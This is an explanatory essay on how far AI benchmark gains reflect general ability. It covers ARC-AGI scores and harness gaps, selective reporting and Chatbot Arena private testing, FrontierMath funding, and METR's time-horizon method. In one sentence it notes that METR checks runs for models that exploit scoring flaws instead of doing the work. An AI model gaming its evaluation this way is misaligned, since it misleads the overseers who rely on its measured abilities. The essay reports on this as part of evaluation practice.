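The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle has a different rule for turning one colored grid into another. The solver must work out the rule from a few example pairs, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, not language or specialist knowledge. The official test questions are private.

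ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with rules that combine several steps. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the original. Leading AI models initially scored about 3%. In that year's public competition, which limited entrants' computing power, the winning team reached 24.03%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the original, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

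ARC Prize believes that this rise partly reflects better reasoning, and that reasoning models have a real but limited ability to adapt to new tasks. It also thinks that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the models had much less adapting to do. Its main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's data files represent colors as numbers, and the model's working correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the color code. The model's training data must have included ARC data. That isn't surprising, since ARC Prize publishes practice puzzles, and it doesn't show how many of the 90 points came from training on similar puzzles.

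### ARC-AGI-3: under 1%, then 63%

*ARC-AGI-3* replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a few possible actions, with no instructions or stated goal. It has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels that build on one another. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and made the private ones different so that practice on the public games would help less.

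When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%. A revised version of ARC Prize's paper, which compares models with a less exceptional human player, put the best launch score at 0.50%.

These scores measure efficiency as well as success, so they are not comparable with scores on ARC-AGI-2. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25% for that level. One that takes five times as many earns 4%, and the testers stop the run at that point. A model could therefore score 4% even if it finished every game.

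The human baseline is also easy to misread. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Still, the early AI results were poor by any measure, and OpenAI admits that GPT-5.5 could barely play.

The low scores lasted only a few months. In the table, the figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the rest come from ARC Prize.

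| Model | Official ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The launch scores are what a skeptic would expect, since models that did well on one kind of puzzle failed on a new kind. The later rise in scores is harder to interpret. Either the models became better at exploring and planning, or their developers began training them on similar games once the format was public.

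The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning said these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the genre, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

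Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness more broadly, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. That is evidence against the strong form of the narrow test-taking charge and for the moderate one, though it comes from a single private benchmark and one pair of models.

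### What the harness gap means

GPT-6 Astra has two official scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best result as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to select which notes to carry from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between turns and condense long conversations.

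OpenAI had complained about this in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that a fair test should use the settings it recommends to customers and uses in its own products.

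Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. An earlier experiment shows why he excluded the first kind. Researchers who had seen a few of the public games built a strategy into a harness, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but didn't transfer to another, where the score stayed at 0%.

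The Provider Adapter harness contains no such strategy, so Astra had to work out the games itself. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score without it. TNW infers that the 99.9% was achieved by a whole system, not by the model alone. This is right, but people also use AI models inside such systems, so the higher score is probably the better guide to what a customer's agent could do on similar games. The fair figure for measuring progress between models is 62.7%, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% also came from the Standard harness.

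The gap between the two scores measures how much Astra gains from better memory. It doesn't show whether Astra had trained on similar games, because that training would raise both scores.

According to TNW, OpenAI announced the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because of the 99.9% score. ARC Prize considers the result a major advance, since Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, but does not claim that the model is AGI, for reasons of content validity. ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argued that the games, like real tasks, involve novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and much real work has neither. EconoTimes (2026) adds that OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work, yet reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of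 professional tasks.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

Defenders of general ability can point out that no single benchmark has to carry the argument. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on this. Epoch assumes that each model has one ability level, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The model's expected score is then:

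score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and a model 20 points above the difficulty should score about 88%. On a benchmark that is 20 points harder, the stronger model's expected score would be 50%.

Epoch fits C, D and a to all the published scores together. Models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test. When models saturate one benchmark, harder benchmarks can extend the scale.

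A single number works as a summary only if scores on different tests rise and fall together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains why this agreement is evidence of a common ability. In a latent factor model, each test score combines the shared ability, a part specific to the test, and random error. If several mathematics tests measure the same skill, their scores should agree despite the differences between the tests, and they should agree more with one another than with scores on tests of other skills.

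A common factor behind benchmark scores need not be a general ability. If a school coaches its pupils for ten different exams, all ten marks may rise together because of the coaching. Similarly, AI developers give each new model more computing power and more training on many kinds of benchmark task. The scores would then rise together even if each gain were fairly narrow.

The ECI also can't measure an ability that none of its tests measure. If every test consists of short problems with checkable answers, the common factor is skill at solving such problems. Adding more tests of this kind would make the estimate more precise but not more general. To find out whether the factor extends to judgment or long, untidy projects, researchers need tests of those things or records of real work.

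An average can also hide large exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, though the same organization designed both tests to measure the same kind of intelligence. Both results are consistent with a single ability score if ARC-AGI-3 is rated as very hard, but that doesn't explain why most people find its games manageable.

### What narrow gains would look like

The skeptics' argument depends on three claims: developers train models on tasks like those in benchmarks, this training raises scores, and the gains don't carry over to other kinds of task. Good evidence supports the first two. Developers routinely train models on verifiable problems, and Gemini's color codes are evidence that it was trained on ARC data. Apple's experiment with Phi-3.5 shows that training on similar tasks can raise a score, at least on a small scale.

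The third claim can be checked with a new kind of test. If gains were purely narrow, newer models should do no better on it than older ones until developers had time to train for it. Scores would then rise on that test but stay flat on similar tests that developers had not trained for. If gains were fully general, newer models should do better on the new test from the first day, by about as much as on familiar ones.

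The results match neither prediction exactly. The launch results on ARC-AGI-3 came closest to the narrow pattern, since every leading model scored near zero. But scores that low can't show whether newer models were slightly better than older ones, and the squared scoring and the harness's poor memory could have hidden real differences between the models. Opus 5's results on Witness fall between the two predictions, because its gain was broad but much smaller than its gain on ARC-AGI-3.

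TNW reports independent tests in which Astra's gains look narrower. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, gave Astra the same score on its general index as its predecessor, despite Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3. Astra improved on long office tasks and made up fewer facts, but did worse on banking support, scientific programming and a benchmark weighted toward economically important tasks. The next day, Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with one that has harder tasks and more private questions, so the old test's age may partly explain the unchanged score.

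Results in mathematics are stronger evidence of general ability. Astra correctly answered seven of ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof project, which required more than familiarity with the form of the questions. But mathematics is among the subjects that developers train on most heavily, so this result shows that skill carries over to new problems within a subject, but doesn't show that it carries over to new kinds of work.

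Together, the results rule out the claim that models learn only to pass particular tests. They support the more moderate claim that models improve most on the kinds of task developers can train on, and less elsewhere. The size of this gap is uncertain because most published scores come from models whose developers already knew the test's format. The next ARC-AGI benchmark could reduce this uncertainty if ARC Prize gives it to models that are already released. Their first-day scores, with a harness that lets them remember what they have learned, would measure general ability better than any later record score.

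## Who chooses the tests and reports the scores

The third premise is that researchers and companies choose the tests and report the scores fairly. Someone has to decide which tasks go into a benchmark, which benchmarks a developer reports, which of many model versions or runs it publishes, and which harness and budget the model gets. Any of these choices can bias a comparison even when every published number is true.

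### How true numbers can mislead

To delay saturation, benchmark builders look for tasks that current models fail. For example, the Terminal-Bench benchmarks test models on technical work done through a command line, a text-only way of operating a computer. Terminal-Bench describes version 3.0 as an effort to collect difficult and diverse tasks, and the best models solved about 34% of the first 74 tasks.

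Choosing tasks for difficulty can make later progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model solves each task in a large pool half the time, and the benchmark's builders keep only the tasks it failed on one attempt. Its recorded score is 0%. On a second attempt, it would score about 50% without having improved.

Even an evaluator with no stake in the result can change the apparent gain by changing the tasks. GPT-6 Astra had tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's old general index, but led by six points on the revised one, though neither model had changed (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to The Code, a newsletter, the revision replaced a banking support test with an office automation test. Astra had done worse than Sol on banking support, but beat it by 69% to 60% on office automation. Artificial Analysis describes the change as part of a longer overhaul, which is a good reason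 for making it.

Developers also choose which results to announce. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI left out GDPval, its test of professional work. When Artificial Analysis ran an adapted version, Astra rated about 45 points below Sol. Astra also scored 68% on a coding test where Sol had scored 72%. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists a test of building financial models in spreadsheets on which Astra scored 15.8%, the highest of any model.

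The harness also matters on the spreadsheet test, where Astra scored 15.8% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 7.9% in ChatGPT. Because of such differences, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and harness. Budgets can differ too, so it helps when evaluators publish them. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5's run cost $20,700 and GPT-5.6 Sol's cost $25,100, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so a larger budget can't explain Opus 5's much higher score.

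### Publishing the best of ten

The effect of choosing among versions or runs is easier to calculate. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all of which would average 80% on a benchmark. The developer tests each version once, and chance shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The developer then publishes only the highest score.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the expected published score is 80 + 1.54 × 2, or about 83.1%. The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions.

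| Versions tested | Expected inflation, in standard deviations | Expected inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

An error of 2 points is realistic, since Terminal-Bench lists margins of 2.0 to 2.5 points for leading models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Picking the highest of the ten scores inflates the result only through error that varies between the ten versions. If the benchmark happens to contain easy questions, all ten scores rise together, and picking the highest does not add to that increase.

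Three points can decide a ranking. If one developer reports the best of ten runs and a rival with an equally good model runs it once, the rival will come out behind about 91% of the time, because its score is equally likely to take any place among the eleven. The effect on a long-term trend is much smaller because, as with contamination, the practice distorts measured growth only when it changes. Switching from one run to the best of ten would add a one-time 3 points or so to the apparent gain.

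The remedy is to run the winner again. Its expected score on a new run is 80%, because the luck that made it the winner doesn't repeat.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million of these contests between 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Kapoor was also a co-author.

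Researchers found that some developers could test many unnamed versions privately and publish a score for only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private versions from academic labs.

To measure the benefit, Cohere entered two identical copies of one of its models. They received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, which differed slightly in their strengths, received 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice but describe the result inconsistently. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while their main text gives about 50 points from twenty.

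LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It attributed the difference between the identical copies' ratings to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. LMArena also denied favoring large companies, saying that any developer could test several versions and that Cohere had tested nine since January, more than OpenAI or xAI.

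Picking the best of many versions exploits ordinary noise, so the overlapping margins don't answer the criticism. The margins for the identical copies were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the calculation above gives an expected gain of about 17 points from picking the best of ten equal versions and 22 points from picking the best of 27. These gains are larger than the operators' figure, which assumes more votes, but far smaller than 100 points. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of the time.

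A developer could gain 100 points by entering ten versions only if the versions differed widely in quality. It would then mostly be finding a better model, which the operators consider a legitimate use of the site. The ranking would be accurate, but the competition would still be unfair, because a rival that didn't know it could enter ten versions had less chance of finding its best one.

Private testing also gives a developer more of the site's prompts and votes, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of this data. The model won 23.5% of contests on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, when trained on none of the data, and 49.9% when the data made up 70% of its training examples. The gains on other tasks were small. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't carry over to ratings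 based on human votes. That is a fair objection about the size of the effect, but the experiment is still a clear example of the narrow practice that skeptics describe.

Llama 4 raised a different problem, because the version Meta entered on the leaderboard was not the one it released. The rating was a real measurement of a model that people couldn't download. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters.

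LMArena has since changed some of its rules. It marked the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes had come in, and published a list of the models it had retired (LMArena, 2025). The site, now called Arena, also requires developers seeking a score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical (Arena, 2026). Developers may still test several versions privately and don't have to publish the scores of those they drop. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withholding scores and a limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. The inflation should now fade after a model's release, but it can still affect the ranking at launch, when most of the press coverage appears.

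### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also be involved in making the test. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024 and kept unpublished so that models couldn't train on them. A few weeks later, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that the mathematicians who wrote the problems should have been told about the funding.

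Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems, and all the solutions except those to 50 held-out problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and didn't receive it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch said it had been free to tell the contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and should have done so more systematically.

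Two of the safeguards were weaker than they sounded. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but The Decoder reports that the agreement was only verbal. In a statement recorded by bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user, project lead Elliot Glazer said that the held-out set didn't yet exist. It therefore couldn't have been used to check o3's score.

Having the solutions doesn't prove that OpenAI misused them. But a company could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use them to choose among versions of a model, which would inflate its score just as publishing the best of ten would. Outsiders couldn't rule this out, and OpenAI's competitors didn't have the same opportunity.

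Epoch promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists donations of $70,000 or more with their dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch can also use the held-out problems to compare a model's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its score on problems whose solutions no developer has. Epoch's newer benchmark of open Erdős problems has no solutions to share.

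### Developers' scores against independent runs

The most direct way to check a developer's score is for someone else to run the same model on the same test. On Terminal-Bench, scores from outside testers are usually lower, by about 1 to 10 points.

| Model and test | Developer's announcement or documents | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.4% | 68.5% |
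| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 83.4% in Codex, 78.2% in Terminus 2 |
| Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 83.1% in Claude Code, 80.4% in Terminus 2 |

The first two rows compare figures from OpenAI's launch table, as reported in AI Insight Log's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*, with *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that runs its own evaluations. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 13.3 points in OpenAI's table but by only 4.7 points in Vals AI's results. Vals AI ran both models in a harness called Terminus 2.

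OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, reported in R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) and a companion table, put GPT-5.5 almost 4 points ahead of Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, the two are level when each runs in its own company's harness, and Fable 5 is 2 points ahead when both run in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so none of these results establishes which model is better.

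A shared harness may suit one model better than another, and a developer's own harness doesn't always produce the higher score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its general index. In Codex, the developer's own harness, both models scored 3 points lower, at 56% and 37%, so Astra's lead was 19 points either way.

OpenAI and ARC Prize agree that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in a run that cost $19,000. When ARC Prize tested Astra with its own standard harness, the score was 37 points lower and the run cost $26,000. François Chollet acknowledged to The Decoder that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this as long as evaluators report the settings and the cost.

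Scores in developers' own tables can also change. In the hours after Astra's launch, OpenAI changed several published scores, including those of competitors. Fortune (2026) found that one score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI's figure for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 had also risen, from 98.6% in the draft it sent to reporters to 99.99%. A spokesperson said that changes between a draft and the final version are normal because the company checks its results before publication. This explains the changes to the draft better than those made after publication.

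These discrepancies don't undermine the rise in scores, because independent evaluators find it too. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, 27 points above its earlier result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lucky selection could not plausibly explain a gap that large. The tasks may still not resemble real work, because independent evaluators can also run unrepresentative tests.

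### How independent the evaluators are

Evaluators can answer the charge of selective reporting by keeping the test private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report, says the organization reports top scores only for task sets it hasn't published. Evaluators can also run the models themselves, as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis do, or publish raw data. After the Llama 4 episode, Chatbot Arena's operators released the results of more than 2,000 contests. Governments have also set up evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which don't need to sell products or attract customers.

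Skeptics can reply that most of these evaluators still depend on the companies they test. Leading models usually run only on their developers' computers, so evaluators have to send even private questions through the company's systems. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission. Testing is also expensive, and if running one model on one benchmark costs $20,000, free computing from the developer is worth a lot to an evaluator.

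METR matters most here because so much of the argument about rapid progress relies on its chart. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors and the AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. But it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. The Indian Express describes this as an exchange in which METR gets free computing credits and helps the companies test their models. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in its assessments of companies.

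Free computing credits are a weaker tie than a salary, but a company that dislikes a result could still withdraw them or refuse access to its next unreleased model. It may also restrict what evaluators publish, and METR's November report on Anthropic contains redactions. Even if METR's funding were fully independent, developers could train models for its tasks without its knowledge.

Beliefs as well as money can bias research. METR warns in its mission description that humanity could lose control of AI systems, so a skeptic might suspect its researchers of favoring alarming results. Some evidence against this is that METR also published the trial skeptics cite most often, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

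The dependence matters more for unreleased models. After a model is released, anyone who can pay for it can repeat METR's tests on the public tasks, so publishing an inflated result would be risky. Outsiders can't repeat tests of an unreleased model, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment and on the company's willingness to let METR report what it found.

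## How a time horizon is calculated and how firm the number is

The fourth premise is that the calculation behind METR's chart is sound. It could go wrong in the choice of tasks, the human working times, the curve METR fits to each model's results, or the trend line through the points.

### From tasks to a single number

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Second Thoughts explains that they combined three sets of tasks because no existing benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the newest models. The first has 66 small software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, covers programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The third, RE-Bench, has open-ended problems in machine-learning research on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.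 The combined set had 170 tasks.

A task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

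METR then pays people with relevant skills, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks while it times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, which is the nth root of the product of n completion times. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is about 4.7. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than they raise the ordinary average.

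Next, METR tries each AI model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable harness and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model about six times on every task in the main set. Software and human reviewers check these runs for cases where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. The time the model takes does not affect the result.

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the model's successes and failures. It fits a curve to them with this formula, where t is the human time in minutes:

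log-odds of success = α − β × log2(t)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when the two are equal. Each time the task length doubles, log2(t) rises by 1 and the log-odds fall by β. A large β means the model's success rate drops steeply as tasks get longer. α sets how far along the task-length scale the drop occurs. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds reach zero, which is 2^(α/β) minutes.

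Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR groups them into families and gives each task in a larger family less weight. A task in a family of four counts half as much as a task with no close variants.

### A worked example

A model with β = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 240 minutes (four hours) has log-odds of success of −0.6 on an eight-hour task, which is one doubling longer, so it should succeed about 35% of the time. On a one-hour task, two doublings shorter, its log-odds are 1.2, and it should succeed about 77% of the time.

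The horizon for a higher success rate is the 50% horizon halved n times, where n is the log-odds of that rate divided by β.

| Success rate | Log-odds | Halvings | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 240 minutes |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.3 | 48 minutes |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.9 | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 | 7.7 | 1.2 minutes |

The last two rows depend heavily on the assumed curve. If 2% of tasks at every length were impossible because of a defect, the 80% horizon would fall only from 48 to about 43 minutes, but the 95% horizon would fall from 8 minutes to between 4 and 5. There would be no 99% horizon, because the model could never succeed on more than 98% of tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because, it says, measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the answer.

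The 80% figure also depends on β, which METR has usually estimated separately for each model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Those two horizons correspond to a β of about 0.4. With a β of 0.6 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have been 58 minutes.

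To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the line rises by a quarter of a doubling each month, the doubling time is four months. In the original study, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms (R² = 0.98).

### How METR ran out of hard tasks

Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves nearly every task, the data show that its 50% horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, but not how far beyond.

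By early 2026, METR was close to this point. In its February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less. A month earlier, METR (2026) had expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Using the new suite, it estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024.

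The larger suite was soon too easy as well. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as warning, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.5 had scored about five hours two and a half months earlier. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, Opus 4.6 would have reached about 6.4 hours, which is inside its confidence interval. It was therefore impossible to tell from this result alone whether progress had sped up.

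In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues addressed the shortage in their November update. The longest of the new tasks reportedly take about 200 hours, or five working weeks. They report a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. At the ends of the interval it grows about 5-fold or about 50-fold, so the data establish fast growth but leave the pace very uncertain.

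Few of the longest tasks have measured human times. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as ones "estimated to take humans far longer" than the originals. Measuring the times is expensive because timing four people on a 200-hour task would take 800 hours of paid work, and some of them might fail. But estimates may be wrong and are hard to check. If experts estimate 200 hours for tasks that would take 100, the leading models' horizons will be too long.

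### The people behind the human times

Witkin objects to the baseliners' hourly pay and also calls them an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the METR researchers' peers. He says METR was less open about this sampling problem than about its unrealistic tasks.

METR typically collected only about four attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

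A small sample matters less if the errors are random. Suppose individual working times on a task typically vary by a factor of two. The mean of four attempts would be off by a factor of about 1.4, but it would be too long for some tasks and too short for others, so most of the error would cancel over 228 tasks. Bias is more serious because it doesn't cancel. If nearly all the baseliners are slower than the people who would normally do the work, adding more baseliners of the same kind won't correct the error.

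METR describes its baseliners as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It asks them to work as fast as they can, but concedes that its times are probably too long because they start each task without the background an employee would have. It suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Naam reports an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer.

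A uniform error would leave the trend unchanged, but Witkin argues that the bias could grow with task length. A specialist has little advantage on a four-minute task but perhaps a large one on a task for which a non-specialist must spend days learning the field. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and 35 months later Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. The table gives a rough calculation of how such a bias would affect the trend, assuming that METR timed the short tasks correctly and overstated the times only for the long ones.

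| Overstatement of long tasks | Corrected horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 4.7 months |
| 3 times | 4 hours | 5.9 months |
| 10 times | 1.2 hours | 8.4 months |

Even in the extreme case, the time horizon rises 18-fold in less than three years. If Witkin is right, the doubling time could be roughly twice as long, but time horizons would still be growing. The argument weakens claims about what a model can do today more than claims about growth, because a "12-hour" model might match only about an hour of a specialist's work.

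Discarding failed attempts biases the horizons in the opposite direction. The people who fail would often have needed longest, so leaving them out makes a task look quicker than it is. If a fourth person in the earlier example gave up but would have needed 16 hours, including that time would raise the geometric mean from 4 hours to about 5.7. In METR's November robustness checks, counting failed human attempts reportedly lengthened the horizons. Nobody has shown that this bias exactly offsets the one Witkin describes, but a critic has to account for both.

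### Whether human time measures difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis make an objection that would apply even if METR's timing were perfect. They praise the care that METR put into its problems. One of these asks for a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones, under a 3,000-word specification, and took human experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. But they object that METR treats this time as the measure of the problem's difficulty and then rates an AI by the length of problem it gets right half the time, which they consider a flawed premise.

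A task can be slow for a person and easy for a computer, or the reverse. Multiplying a thousand pairs of large numbers by hand takes days, but a computer can do it easily. Marking every r in "strawberry", an example Marcus and Davis cite, takes a person seconds, but language models were well known to struggle with it. Marcus and Davis were responding to people who had used METR's chart to predict that AI would soon handle most messy mental work lasting over an hour.

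METR's data partly support the objection. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nobody could have predicted from human time alone which tasks would fall into each group.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found the same pattern across 26 AI models. If a model's chance of success depended only on a task's length and runs were independent, a model would have passed all its runs or failed all of them on about 60% of tasks. The actual share was 83%, so something besides length must make a task easy or hard for a given model.

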